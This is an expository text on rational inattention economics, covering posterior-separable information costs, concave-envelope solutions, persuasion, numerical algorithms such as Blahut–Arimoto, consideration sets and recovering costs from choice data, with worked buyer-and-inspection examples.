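With two states, N_a is a curve over the beliefs from 0 to 1. It is a straight line minus a strictly convex function, so it is shaped like an arch. An experiment with two posteriors gives a point on each of two arches. The weights that average the posteriors to the prior also average the heights of these points, so the average net utility is the height of the chord between them at the prior. For the strict inspection, with the Shannon cost at a price of 1, the net utility of buying at 0.8 is 1.300 and that of walking away at 0.4 is 1.273. The chord's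 height at 0.5 is 1.280. Adding T(μ), which is −0.693, gives 0.587, which is the payoff of 0.65 less the cost of 0.063.

The best experiment is the one with the highest chord over the prior. The height of the highest chord over each belief gives the concave envelope of the arches, the lowest concave function on or above all of them. The value of the problem is the envelope's height at the prior plus T(μ). If the envelope coincides with an arch at the prior, the decision-maker does best to learn nothing and take that arch's action. If it lies above all the arches there, she should learn.

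### The buyer's problem solved

Suppose the buyer, who starts from an even prior and gets 1 for the right decision, pays a Shannon price of 1. T(γ) is then −H(γ), and the two net utilities are

N_buy(γ) = γ + H(γ) and N_walk(γ) = 1 − γ + H(γ).

The two arches are mirror images that cross at a belief of 0.5. The slope of N_buy is 1 − ln(γ/(1 − γ)), which is zero when the odds of a sound machine are e to 1, so this arch peaks at γ = e/(1 + e) = 0.731, where its height is ln(1 + e) = 1.313. The other arch reaches the same height at its peak, γ = 0.269. A level line at 1.313 touches both peaks and lies above the arches everywhere else, so no chord is higher at the prior than the one that joins the peaks.

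The best experiment therefore leads to the posteriors 0.731 and 0.269, each with probability one half. The mechanic produces them by passing a sound machine with probability 0.731 and failing a faulty one with the same probability. Entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.582, so the experiment costs 0.111 nats. The buyer is right 73.1 per cent of the time, so her expected payoff net of this cost is 0.731 − 0.111 = 0.620. Her net payoff would be 0.613 with the even-handed inspection, 0.587 with the strict one and 0.5 if she guessed.

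The line is level here only because the problem is symmetric. The second buyer gains 1 from a sound machine, loses 3 on a faulty one and gets 0 if he doesn't buy, so his net utilities are 4γ − 3 + H(γ) for buying and H(γ) for not buying. The line that touches both arches slopes upwards and meets them at 0.968 and 0.356, neither of which is a peak. Starting from an even prior, he buys with probability 0.235. His expected payoff is 0.205 and his information cost is 0.162, which leaves 0.043. He buys only when he is 97 per cent sure that the machine is sound, although a belief just above 0.75 would be enough if he couldn't learn more. If his prior were below 0.356 or above 0.968, he would learn nothing.

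Multiplying H by κ in both arches changes the cost of information. The first buyer's higher posterior becomes 1/(1 + e^(−1/κ)), the formula that Caplin and Dean tested with a prize of 1, and her net value becomes κ ln[(1 + e^(1/κ))/2].

| Price κ | Posteriors | Information (nats) | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.982 and 0.018 | 0.603 | 0.151 | 0.831 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 and 0.119 | 0.328 | 0.164 | 0.717 |
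| 1 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.622 and 0.378 | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.562 |
| 5 | 0.550 and 0.450 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.525 |

As the price rises, she learns less, but her spending on information first rises and then falls. At an even prior she always learns something, however high the price, because the net-utility curves cross there in a dip and a short enough chord always lies above the dip. At a prior of 0.6 she would stop learning once the price passed 2.47.

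### The Lagrangean lemma

With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle, the arches become domes and the line becomes a plane. Caplin and colleagues state the general result, for any finite number of states, as the Lagrangean lemma. A choice of posteriors and actions is optimal if and only if there are a constant c and a number θ(j) for every state j except the last, such that

N_a(γ) ≤ c + Σ θ(j) γ(j) for every available action a and every posterior γ,

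with equality whenever the decision-maker takes action a at posterior γ. The right-hand side is the height of a flat surface, a hyperplane. Each chosen action touches it at its own posterior, and no action rises above it anywhere. The last state needs no number of its own because its probability is one minus the sum of the others. The θ(j) are Lagrange multipliers and give the slope of the surface as probability moves from the last state to state j. For the second buyer, c is 0.440 and θ, the slope with respect to the probability that the machine is sound, is 0.592. The lemma also covers costs whose T depends on the prior, since the prior is fixed within a single problem.

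The condition is sufficient for optimality. Any strategy with the same prior has net utilities that are at most the heights of the surface at its posteriors. Because the surface is flat, those heights average to its height at the prior. The strategy that touches the surface attains this height, so it is optimal.

The argument for necessity starts from the set of all points on or below some chord. Caplin and Dean prove that this set is convex and contains its boundary. At the prior, the best chord passes through a boundary point of the set. Because the set is convex, there is a flat surface that passes through that point and is nowhere below the set. The net utilities of the chosen actions can't be above this surface, and their average is on it, so each of them must be on it too.

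The inequality also applies to actions that the decision-maker never takes. Suppose the seller offers the first buyer a third option that pays her s in either state. Its net utility, s + H(γ), peaks at s + 0.693 when her belief is 0.5. If s is below 0.620, the whole curve stays under the line at 1.313 and she ignores the offer. If s is above 0.620, the curve rises above the line and she takes the offer without learning anything. At the threshold she is indifferent. Caplin and Dean use an action of this kind to show that a problem can have several optimal strategies.

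### Why the usual first-order conditions were not enough

Economists normally solve such a problem with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. They attach a multiplier to each constraint and check that no small change in any variable raises the objective. In an early draft, Matějka and McKay applied these conditions with the posteriors and their probabilities as the variables. Caplin and Dean showed that every optimum satisfies the conditions, but that some strategies far from optimal also satisfy them.

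Their counterexample works with the payoffs used here. Suppose the buyer learns nothing and always buys, which earns her 0.5. Walking away then has probability zero, so its posterior can be anything. Set it equal to the prior, 0.5. Changing only that posterior doesn't affect her payoff, because it has probability zero. Raising only the probability of walking away doesn't help either, because the two actions are worth the same at a belief of 0.5. The strategy therefore satisfies every condition, although she could earn 0.620 by changing the posteriors and the probabilities together. This can happen because the objective multiplies probabilities by functions of the posteriors, and such products are not concave.

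The strategy fails the lemma's test. The line that touches N_buy at 0.5 has a slope of 1, so at a belief of 0.4 its height is 1.093, which is below N_walk's value of 1.273. The first-order conditions compare N_walk with the line only at the posterior 0.5, where the two are equal.

Denti makes the first-order conditions sufficient as well as necessary by choosing the joint probability of each action and each state, instead of choosing the posterior and its probability separately. An action taken with probability P at posterior γ adds P × T(γ) to the cost, which is a convex function of the joint probabilities for any convex T. The objective is therefore concave, and the only constraints are that the joint probabilities are nonnegative and add up to the prior in each state. Matějka and McKay already did much the same for the Shannon cost in their published article, by choosing the probability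 of each action in each state. Denti's version covers all posterior-separable costs, and the number of variables is only the number of actions times the number of states.

### The link with persuasion

Caplin and Dean took the construction from *Bayesian Persuasion*, where Kamenica and Gentzkow had used it two years earlier for a problem in which information is free. The prosecutor's payoff in their example is 0 when the judge's posterior is below 0.5, where she acquits, and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher. The concave envelope of this step function rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays at 1. At the prior of 0.3, the envelope's height is 0.6, which is the conviction rate under the prosecutor's best investigation. The line segment at that point joins the investigation's two posteriors, 0 and 0.5.

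The two problems differ in the curve under the envelope. The buyer chooses her own action at each posterior, so without a cost her curve is the convex V. The highest chord of V joins the two certainties, and she has a reason to learn less only once T is subtracted. The prosecutor chooses the posteriors of someone else, who then acts in her own interest. His payoff can jump or bend in any way as her belief changes, so he may not want the investigation to reveal the whole truth, even when it costs him nothing.

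In *Costly Persuasion* (2014), Gentzkow and Kamenica combined the two. Their sender pays for the investigation in proportion to the expected fall in uncertainty. The method still works because this cost, like the sender's payoff, is an average over posteriors. Suppose the prosecutor pays 1 per nat of expected reduction in Shannon entropy. The higher posterior stays at 0.5, but the lower one rises from 0 to 0.035, because the marginal cost of proving innocence grows without limit as the posterior approaches 0. The prosecutor now wins convictions against 57 per cent of defendants instead of 60 and pays 0.151, and the investigation clears one in twenty guilty defendants.

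### When the cost is not linear

If the cost is not linear in mixtures, the net utility curves are no longer fixed. Suppose the first buyer's cost is the square of the mutual information, a cost Dean discusses in his lecture. The amount that a posterior of 0.8 adds to her cost then depends on how much information the rest of the experiment carries, so she can't draw the net utility of buying until she knows the whole solution.

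She can still find the optimum in this case. At I nats, the marginal cost is 2I per nat, so she should behave as if she faced a constant price of 2I. The earlier formula gives the information she would acquire at any constant price κ, and that amount satisfies κ = 2I when κ = 0.561. She then acquires 0.281 nats, reaches the posteriors 0.856 and 0.144, and has an expected payoff of 0.777 after subtracting the information cost. This solution is the true optimum because the cost, the square of the information, is convex. Bloedel and colleagues credit Lipnowski and Ravid with a more general result, which extends the tangency condition to costs that are posterior-separable locally but not globally.

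The search is easy here because the cost depends on a single posterior-separable quantity. Bloedel and colleagues study a wider family that contains all posterior-separable costs, and they reduce the problem to finding a saddle point, where the baseline weights on the actions maximise an expression and the multipliers minimise it. A posterior-separable problem always has a solution that uses no more actions than there are states, but under most Csiszár costs some problems require one more.

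### Many states and unused actions

Drawing the envelope works well for two states but soon becomes impossible as states are added. A grid of beliefs in steps of one percentage point has 101 points with two states, 5,151 with three and about four trillion with ten. Denti's program uses no grid and has 50 variables with ten states and five actions. But the number of states can itself grow quickly: if the buyer is unsure whether each of 20 parts of the machine is sound or faulty, there are more than a million states.

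Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu showed that in some persuasion problems, no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the sender's best payoff unless P = NP, as *Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints* (2020) reports. Their sender addresses many receivers in public, and together the receivers are equivalent to one receiver with a very long list of actions. A person who chooses among a few actions of her own does not face this difficulty. *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2016) shows that when the sender can speak to each receiver privately, finding his best payoff is equivalent to evaluating a concave envelope, this time over sets of receivers who act as he wishes.

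The form of T also affects how easily the problem can be solved. At a chosen posterior, the slope of T equals the action's payoffs minus the multipliers, so finding the posterior requires inverting this relation to get from slopes to beliefs. For the Shannon cost, the inverse is a simple exponential formula, which is why the examples above take a few lines. Bloedel and colleagues point out that several newer costs, including those of Hébert and Woodford and of Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, have a simple T but no known simple inverse. They also propose a family of costs, nested Shannon entropy, for which both are simple.

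Even with the Shannon cost, solving the problem requires working out which actions the decision-maker uses. Caplin and Dean's example has three actions. One pays 2 in the first state only, another pays 2 in the second state only, and the third pays 1.5 in both. Suppose the price of information is 1. If the decision-maker's prior probability of the first state is between 0.455 and 0.545, she takes the safe action without learning. From 0.545 to 0.898 she learns and chooses between the safe action and the first, and above 0.898 she takes the first action without learning. Below 0.455 the pattern is symmetric, with the second action in place of the first. With ten actions there are 1,023 possible combinations of used actions, too many to check by hand.

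Matějka and McKay's logit formula narrows the problem down. Write P(a) for the overall probability of taking action a. Then the probability of taking it in state ω is

P(a | ω) = P(a) e^(u(a, ω)/κ) / Σ P(b) e^(u(b, ω)/κ), the sum running over all actions b.

The only unknowns are the overall probabilities of the actions, and the optimal ones maximise κ Σ μ(ω) ln[Σ P(a) e^(u(a, ω)/κ)]. This function is concave, but its maximum seldom has a closed form. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, calls the overall probabilities the challenging object in the theory.

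### Numerical methods

The standard numerical method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which comes from information theory. It starts from a guess of the overall probability of each action, uses the logit formula to calculate the choice probabilities in each state, averages them over the prior to get a new guess, and repeats. For the second buyer, if the first guess is that he buys half the time, the next guesses are 0.389, 0.332, 0.300 and 0.279, and they converge to the correct 0.235. Engh shows that each step shifts probability towards the actions with the highest marginal benefit, and that the algorithm is closely related to the Sinkhorn algorithm, which computes an optimal matching between two distributions. He also extends the theory to infinite sets of actions, which justifies replacing a continuum of prices or portfolios with a fine grid. *Attention elasticities and invariant information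 costs* gives a similar alternating algorithm for α-mutual information.

The algorithm is slow to discard actions. At every step it multiplies the probability of an unused action by a factor below one, so the probability never reaches zero. Suppose the seller's safe offer to the first buyer is 0.60, just below the 0.620 at which she would accept it. Once the other probabilities are nearly right, each step reduces the probability of the safe offer by about 2 per cent, so halving it takes about 34 steps.

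Armenter, Müller-Itten and Stangebye (2021), in *Geometric Methods for Finite Rational Inattention*, represent each action as a point with one coordinate, e^(u(a, ω)/κ), for each state ω. Randomising over actions gives the points between them, and the decision-maker chooses the point b in this region that maximises Σ μ(ω) ln b(ω). For the first buyer, the actions are the points (2.718, 1) and (1, 2.718). The best mixture is their midpoint, (1.859, 1.859), and her net value is ln 1.859 ≈ 0.620. Searching for b instead of the actions' probabilities keeps the number of dimensions equal to the number of states, however many actions there are. The best b is always unique, even when the probabilities are not. Their algorithm, a version of sequential quadratic programming, ran orders of magnitude faster than Blahut–Arimoto on a price-setting problem with fine grids. The published version (2024)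 also applies the method to dynamic problems.

*Estimation of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Zhu, 2026) ranks the methods differently. Zhu estimates people's preferences from their choices, which requires solving the problem again for every person, simulated taste and trial value of the parameters. Blahut–Arimoto was the fastest of four methods at all three prices of information tested, ahead of a general-purpose routine for sequential quadratic programming. Its lead shrank at higher prices, where more options had probabilities close to zero. The two results are compatible, since Armenter and colleagues wrote a specialised routine and tested it on large menus of which people use only a small part. Zhu's own method, Newton–BA, starts with the much faster Newton–Raphson iteration and switches to Blahut–Arimoto when a probability gets close to zero. *Demand Estimation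 for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (2026) uses Newton–BA to solve each simulated consumer's problem in a market.

None of these methods fully determines which actions people use, because it is hard to distinguish numerically between a probability of zero and a very small one. Armenter and colleagues therefore calculate "covers", sets of actions guaranteed to contain the decision-maker's choice with at least a given probability, such as 99 per cent, despite any remaining error in the solution. An economist can then test the theory by looking at the actions outside the cover, which people should almost never take.

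## What the cost implies for the chosen posteriors

The tangent line or plane that solves a decision problem also restricts the posteriors an optimal decision-maker can reach. Some of these restrictions hold for every posterior-separable cost. The best known restriction, that posteriors stay the same when the prior changes a little, requires the same T for all priors. The logit formula requires Shannon's function. Caplin and Dean derived most of the restrictions in 2013 for the Shannon cost and then checked which ones hold for another strictly convex T.

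### One posterior for each action

Suppose the buyer's mechanic grades machines A, B or C. Grades A and B each have probability 0.2 and raise her belief that the machine is sound to 0.9 and 0.7 respectively, while grade C lowers it to 0.3. She buys after an A or a B. If the mechanic instead reports A and B as a single "pass", her belief after a pass is 0.8, and her decisions and expected payoff don't change. But the Shannon cost at a price of 1 falls from 0.139 to 0.126, because T at the average of two beliefs is lower than the average of T at those beliefs.

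An optimal decision-maker therefore never takes the same action at two different posteriors. Woodford, and Matějka and McKay, used this result for the Shannon cost, but the argument needs only that discarding information strictly lowers the cost, so it applies to every posterior-separable cost with a strictly convex T. If T is convex but not strictly convex, like the residual variance of a numerical state, merging two signals that lead to the same action may not lower the cost, and keeping them separate can be optimal too. Because each signal corresponds to one action, Zhu can write both the payoff and the Shannon cost in terms of choice probabilities and leave signals out of his estimation.

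Where T is smooth, two actions can share a posterior only if they give the same payoff in every state, because both net utilities touch the plane at that posterior and so have the same height and slope there. For example, if the seller offers the same machine in two colours and the buyer doesn't care about colour, she buys either one at the same posterior, and only her total probability of buying matters.

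### No more posteriors than states

With two states, some optimum uses at most two posteriors, and with three states at most three. Other optima can use more, as in the tie described earlier, where the seller's safe offer pays 0.620 in either state. All three net-utility curves then touch the line at 1.313, at the beliefs 0.269, 0.5 and 0.731. At a prior of 0.6, the buyer can learn and then buy with probability 0.716 and walk away with probability 0.284. She can also buy with probability 0.433 and otherwise take the offer. Both plans are optimal, and so is any mixture of them, which uses all three posteriors.

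*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2026) gives the general argument for a sender who has a limited number of messages. The argument applies here because the sender's payoff is also an average over posteriors. If the decision-maker keeps the posteriors and actions fixed and shifts probability among the posteriors so that they still average to the prior, the payoff changes at a constant rate. At an optimum this rate must be zero, since otherwise a shift in one direction or the other would raise the payoff. The decision-maker can therefore continue the shift until one posterior has probability zero, and drop it.

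When no further shift is possible, the remaining posteriors are affinely independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others with weights (positive or negative) that add up to one. At most two points on a line can be affinely independent, and at most three in a triangle, so this limits the number of posteriors. Affine independence also means that the prior and the posteriors determine how often each posterior occurs. Caplin and colleagues show that every optimum is a mixture of optima with affinely independent posteriors.

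Ties like the buyer's are rare. For the Shannon cost, Caplin and Dean prove that the optimum is unique at every prior if the actions' vectors, with coordinates e^(u(a, ω)/κ) across states ω, are affinely independent. In the example, the vector for the safe offer is halfway between those for buying and walking away, so this condition fails. The tie disappears if the offer is slightly better or worse.

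### The same actions, the same posteriors

Suppose two decision problems have the same prior but different menus, and the decision-maker uses the same actions in both. Then she has the same posteriors in both. Either plan is feasible in either problem, so they must be equally good. If they led to different posteriors for some action, she could toss a coin between the plans and merge the two posteriors at which she takes that action. She would then do strictly better than under either plan, which is impossible if both are optimal.

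This holds for every posterior-separable cost and is mainly useful for options that nobody takes. If the seller offers the buyer 0.60 for certain, she turns it down and her posteriors stay at 0.731 and 0.269, so the offer doesn't change what she learns.

### Locally invariant posteriors

Suppose the Shannon price is still 1, but before calling the mechanic the buyer hears that this make of machine is reliable, and her prior rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Her net utilities depend on her payoffs and on T, and neither has changed. The line that touches the two curves at 0.731 and 0.269 therefore still lies above them everywhere else, and the chord between those two points is still the highest over her prior. She ends up with the same two posteriors as before, as she would from any prior between 0.269 and 0.731.

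The probabilities of the posteriors do change, because they have to average to the new prior. With two states, the probability of buying is

P(buy) = (μ − γ_walk) / (γ_buy − γ_walk),

where γ_buy and γ_walk are the posteriors at which she buys and walks away. It is 0.5 at the old prior and 0.716 at the new one, and each percentage point on the prior adds 1/(0.731 − 0.269) = 2.16 points. Someone who has observed the two posteriors can predict her behaviour at every prior in between without knowing her payoffs, T or the price of information.

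The inspection has to change with the prior to keep the posteriors the same. At a prior of 0.5, the mechanic passes 73 per cent of sound machines and 27 per cent of faulty ones. At 0.6, the best inspection passes 87 per cent of sound machines and 48 per cent of faulty ones. If the buyer kept the old inspection, a pass would raise her belief to 0.803, which is more certainty than she wants to pay for.

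The argument fails if T depends on the prior, because the curves then move when the prior does. With the chi-squared cost described earlier and a price of 0.5, the buyer's posteriors at a prior of μ are 0.5 ± μ(1 − μ). They are 0.75 and 0.25 at a prior of 0.5, 0.74 and 0.26 at 0.6, and 0.71 and 0.29 at 0.7. Within any one problem this cost behaves like the others, so only a comparison across priors can reveal the difference.

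Caplin and colleagues' formal version of the property also applies when an action is removed from the menu. If the decision-maker uses three actions and one is withdrawn, the other two keep their posteriors at any prior that lies between those posteriors.

The word "locally" must be read carefully when there are three or more states. Suppose a buyer must buy one of three machines, exactly one of which is sound, and gets a payoff of 1 if she buys the sound one. At a Shannon price of 1, she considers all three machines if each has a prior probability above 0.212. Whichever machine she buys, she is 57.6 per cent sure that it is sound and gives each of the others a probability of 21.2 per cent. Small changes to the prior in any direction do not change these posterior probabilities.

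If the priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, she never buys the third machine. Her posterior is (0.585, 0.215, 0.2) when she buys the first and (0.215, 0.585, 0.2) when she buys the second. Moving some prior probability from the first machine to the second doesn't affect these posteriors. But if the prior of the third machine falls to 0.15 and that of the second rises to 0.35, the posterior for the first machine becomes (0.621, 0.229, 0.15). The old posteriors both give the third machine 0.2, so no weighted average of them equals the new prior. With fewer posteriors than states, invariance therefore holds only for priors that are weighted averages of the posteriors.

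### When a person pays for certainty

At a Shannon price κ of 1, learning for certain whether the machine is sound costs the buyer only 0.693, yet she never does so, however much is at stake. Suppose she has reached a belief of 0.999 that it is sound, and a right decision is worth x more than a wrong one. Removing the remaining doubt gains her x with probability 0.001 and costs κ times the remaining entropy of 0.0079, so it is worthwhile only if x is at least 7.9κ. At a belief of 0.999999, x must be at least 14.8κ. This threshold grows without limit as the doubt shrinks, so for any x she stops before reaching certainty.

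Chosen posteriors don't exclude any state when T becomes infinitely steep as the probability of a state approaches zero, even though its value stays finite. The slope of T at a chosen posterior has to match a difference in payoffs, which is finite. This steepness condition holds for most of the costs in use, and *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) assumes it to rule out posteriors that exclude a state.

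If the slope stays finite, certainty has an affordable price. For Caplin and Dean's generalised entropies with two states, the slope of T is

κ [γ^(1 − ρ) − (1 − γ)^(1 − ρ)] / (1 − ρ),

with κ ln(γ/(1 − γ)) as the limit at ρ = 1. In the buyer's symmetric problem, with x at stake, she learns until this slope equals x. When ρ is below 1, the slope at certainty is κ/(1 − ρ), so she learns the truth as soon as x reaches that value. The table gives the probability that she decides correctly.

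| Stake x, in multiples of κ | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 (Shannon) | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.674 | 0.622 | 0.562 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.831 | 0.731 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.809 |

Some subjects in the 2013 experiment made no mistakes at one of the prizes. That alone doesn't refute the Shannon cost, since a person who is right 98 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 50 rounds. Caplin and Dean used the κ they had estimated at another prize to calculate each of these subjects' chance of making no mistakes, and rejected the Shannon model if that chance was below 10 per cent.

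### Invariant likelihood ratios and the logit rule

With the Shannon cost, the tangency condition turns into equations that one can solve by hand. Write γ_a for the posterior at which the decision-maker takes action a. If a little probability moves from state ω′ to state ω, the net utility of a changes at the rate

[u(a, ω) − κ ln γ_a(ω)] − [u(a, ω′) − κ ln γ_a(ω′)].

This is the slope of the plane in that direction, so it is the same for every chosen action. The quantity in the brackets can therefore differ between two chosen actions only by a constant that is the same in all states. The constant has to be zero, because the average of the bracket over the states, weighted by γ_a, is the net utility of a, and the net utilities of all the chosen actions lie on one plane. So for any two chosen actions a and b, and every state ω,

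γ_a(ω) / γ_b(ω) = e^([u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)]/κ).

Caplin and Dean call these the invariant likelihood ratio equations. The ratio depends only on the two actions' payoffs in that state, not on the prior, the payoffs in other states, or the rest of the menu. For the buyer who gains 1 from a sound machine and loses 3 on a faulty one, the ratio of his two posteriors must be e for sound and e^(−3) for faulty. Since the probabilities of sound and faulty sum to one at each posterior, the two equations give 0.968 and 0.356 as the probabilities of sound, the same values found earlier from the tangent line.

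*On Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026) counts the restrictions these equations impose. If the decision-maker uses k actions, the posterior for each action must satisfy k − 1 linear restrictions, one from each of the other actions. A belief over three states has two free numbers, so the two restrictions that come with three actions determine each posterior. That is why the buyer's posteriors did not depend on the prior when she considered all three machines.

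The logit rule needs only one more step. The equations imply that γ_a(ω) divided by e^(u(a, ω)/κ) is the same for every chosen action. Since the posteriors average to the prior, the common value must be μ(ω)/Z(ω), where

Z(ω) = Σ P(b) e^(u(b, ω)/κ), the sum running over all actions b.

Bayes' rule then gives the logit formula of Matějka and McKay, P(a | ω) = P(a) e^(u(a, ω)/κ) / Z(ω). In the ordinary logit model, payoffs alone determine how likely each option is. Here the formula also adds κ ln P(a) to each action's payoff in every state, which favours actions that the decision-maker takes more often overall. The prior enters through this term. The buyer with the loss of 3 buys 23.5 per cent of the time overall, so the formula implies that he buys 45.5 per cent of the sound machines and 1.5 per cent of the faulty ones.

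The bonus also allows an action to have probability zero, which the ordinary logit never does. But the formula holds automatically for any action with P(a) = 0, so it can't show whether leaving the action out is a mistake. For that one has to check that the action's net utility stays below the plane everywhere. The highest point of the net utility of c relative to the plane is κ times the logarithm of the sum

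Σ μ(ω) e^(u(c, ω)/κ) / Z(ω).

The test is therefore whether this sum is at most 1 for every action and equal to 1 for those the decision-maker uses. For the buyer who turned down 0.60 for certain, Z is 1.859 in both states, so the sum is e^0.6/1.859 = 0.98. This is 2 per cent short of 1, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm discards the offer at that rate.

### Three actions, worked through

The thresholds in Caplin and Dean's example also follow from the likelihood ratios. The example has a bet on each state that pays 2 if it is right, a safe action that pays 1.5, and a price of 1. Suppose the decision-maker uses the safe action and the bet on state 1, and let s be her probability of state 1 when she plays safe. The bet pays 0.5 more than the safe action in state 1 and 1.5 less in state 2. When she bets, her probability of state 1 is therefore e^0.5 s and her probability of state 2 is e^(−1.5)(1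 − s). These add up to one when s = 0.545, which makes the posterior for the bet 0.898. By symmetry, if she instead uses the safe action and the bet on state 2, her probabilities of state 1 are 0.455 and 0.102, respectively.

| Prior probability of state 1 | What she does | Posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.102 | bets on state 2 without learning | the prior |
| 0.102 to 0.455 | learns, then bets on state 2 or plays safe | 0.102 and 0.455 |
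| 0.455 to 0.545 | plays safe without learning | the prior |
| 0.545 to 0.898 | learns, then plays safe or bets on state 1 | 0.545 and 0.898 |
| above 0.898 | bets on state 1 without learning | the prior |

The most uncertain person, whose prior is 0.5, learns nothing. Learning and then choosing between the two bets would leave her 1.434 after the cost of information, whereas the safe action pays 1.5. She would need to be well informed before a bet became attractive, and that much information costs too much.

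Once the prior is above 0.545, she starts to learn. As the prior rises through this range, the posteriors stay at 0.545 and 0.898, while the probability of betting rises from 0.156 at a prior of 0.6 to 0.439 at 0.7 and 0.721 at 0.8. She never bets on state 2 in this range. At a prior of 0.7, state 2 has a probability of 0.3, but the test for the bet on it gives 0.87, the same as at every other prior in the range, because the plane is the same.

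When the price of information falls below about 0.82, learning and then betting is worth more than 1.5 even at a prior of 0.5. The safe action's curve then lies entirely below the line that joins the two bets, so she doesn't use it at any prior. An action can thus go unused because information is too expensive or because it is too cheap.

### How actions drop out of consideration

Marketing researchers have long used the term "consideration set" for the few products a shopper chooses among. Recent economic models mostly take the set as given. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, define it as the actions chosen with positive probability at the optimum, and use the test for unchosen actions to identify them.

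In their simplest problem, exactly one of several products is good. With ten products, a payoff of 1 for the good one, a price of information of 1, and prior probabilities that fall by a fifth from each product to the next, the three likeliest products have priors of 0.224, 0.179 and 0.143. The consumer considers only these three and chooses them with probabilities 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, so the likeliest product gets almost four times the share of the third, although its prior is only 1.6 times as high. Whichever she chooses, she is 31.5 per cent sure that it is the good one. The fourth product has a prior of 0.115, just below the threshold of 0.116. She never chooses it and learns nothing about it, so her belief remains 0.115.

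If she considered only the first and third products in the same problem, the logit formula and Bayes' rule would both hold with positive probabilities for the two, so those equations alone would not reveal an error. The test for the second product gives 1.14, which shows that leaving it out is a mistake.

When the values of the products are independent, the consumer considers those whose expected value of e^(u/κ) is above a cutoff, where κ is the cost of information per nat. Because this function is convex, a risky product has an advantage over a safe one with the same average value, as she can learn about it and take it only when it is good. Caplin and colleagues give an example with a safe product worth 5.5 and five risky ones, each worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. When κ is 30, she takes the safe product without learning. When κ is 20, she considers all six products, and she takes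 the safe one to avoid learning more. The chance that all the risky ones are bad is then about 4 per cent, up from 3 per cent beforehand. When κ is 2, she considers only the risky products. When κ is 1, she considers the safe product again, but takes it after finding that the risky ones are probably all bad.

If the values are correlated, there is no cutoff, because an action's worth depends on when the others do badly. Suppose two states are equally likely and the price is 10. Action a pays 5 in both states. Action b pays 6 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, an average of 3. Action c pays nothing in state 1 and 15 in state 2, an average of 7.5. The decision-maker chooses c 96.5 per cent of the time and b otherwise. She never chooses a, although it pays more on average than b. When she chooses b, she is 89 per cent sure of state 1, where b pays more than a and c pays nothing.

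The test also gives the payoff a new product needs to win any customers. A product with the same payoff in both states needs more than 5.10. One with a payoff only in state 2 needs more than 15 there, or 7.5 on average, while one with a payoff only in state 1 needs more than 6 there, or 3 on average. The required average is lowest for a product that does well in state 1 because the existing choice does badly in that state.

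### Free advice before costly learning

In all these problems, the prior is the belief from which learning starts. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, use this fact to study a person who receives free advice and then decides how much more to learn, such as a doctor who sees an algorithm's risk score before ordering tests. In their model, the advice replaces the prior with a new belief, and the cost has the same T at every prior. They ask whether the advice improves the final decision, without counting the cost of learning.

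With two states, free advice never makes the decision worse on average, whatever the payoffs. Suppose it moves the first buyer's belief from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.4. She still learns until her belief reaches 0.731 or 0.269, so she is right 73.1 per cent of the time, the same as without the advice. The advice only lowers her cost of learning, from 0.111 to 0.091. If it instead moves her belief to 0.8 or 0.2, she acts at once and is right 80 per cent of the time.

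With three states, advice can lower the quality of decisions. In an example by Chen and colleagues, a patient is severely ill, mildly ill or unsuitable for treatment, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The payoffs from treatment are 3, 1 and −3 respectively, the payoff from no treatment is 0, and the Shannon price is 1. Without advice, the doctor runs tests and treats 86 per cent of severe cases, 44 per cent of mild cases and 1.4 per cent of unsuitable ones. Her average payoff is 0.364 before subtracting the tests' cost of 0.244.

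Now an algorithm identifies every severe case at no information cost, and the doctor treats those patients. Among the others, the benefit of finding mild cases no longer justifies testing, so she treats none of them, and the average payoff falls to 0.300. Before the algorithm, the chance of finding a severe case helped justify the tests, which also benefited patients with mild cases.

The doctor's payoff net of the cost of testing rises from 0.120 to 0.300. Under the Shannon cost, free advice never reduces this net payoff, because she can still run the experiment she would have run without it, and the average cost of that experiment after the advice is no higher than before. Other choices of T don't guarantee this. Chen and colleagues construct an example with a quadratic T in which the advice lowers both the quality of the decision and the net payoff.

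## Recognising and recovering the cost from choices (2015–2026)

The results so far start from a cost and derive choices from it. An analyst who observes choices has to work backwards, because she can't see the effort or time that went into them. She wants to know whether any information cost explains the choices and, if so, whether it is posterior-separable and what its T looks like.

### Choices in each state

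To recover the cost of information from choices, an analyst needs state-dependent choice data, which give the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary market data rarely include these probabilities, but they can be found where the analyst knows more than the person choosing. For example, an economist knows whether a price tag includes sales tax even when shoppers don't notice. Psychologists have long collected such data in perception experiments.

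Caplin and colleagues illustrate it with a person whose prior is even and who takes action a with probability 0.4 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, and action b otherwise. This is the strict inspection seen from outside, with buying as action a. Bayes' rule gives the belief that goes with each action:

γ_a(ω) = μ(ω) P(a | ω) / P(a).

The result is 0.8 for a and 0.4 for b, the same as the posteriors after a pass and a fail. These are the revealed posteriors. They and their probabilities, 0.25 and 0.75, make up the revealed experiment.

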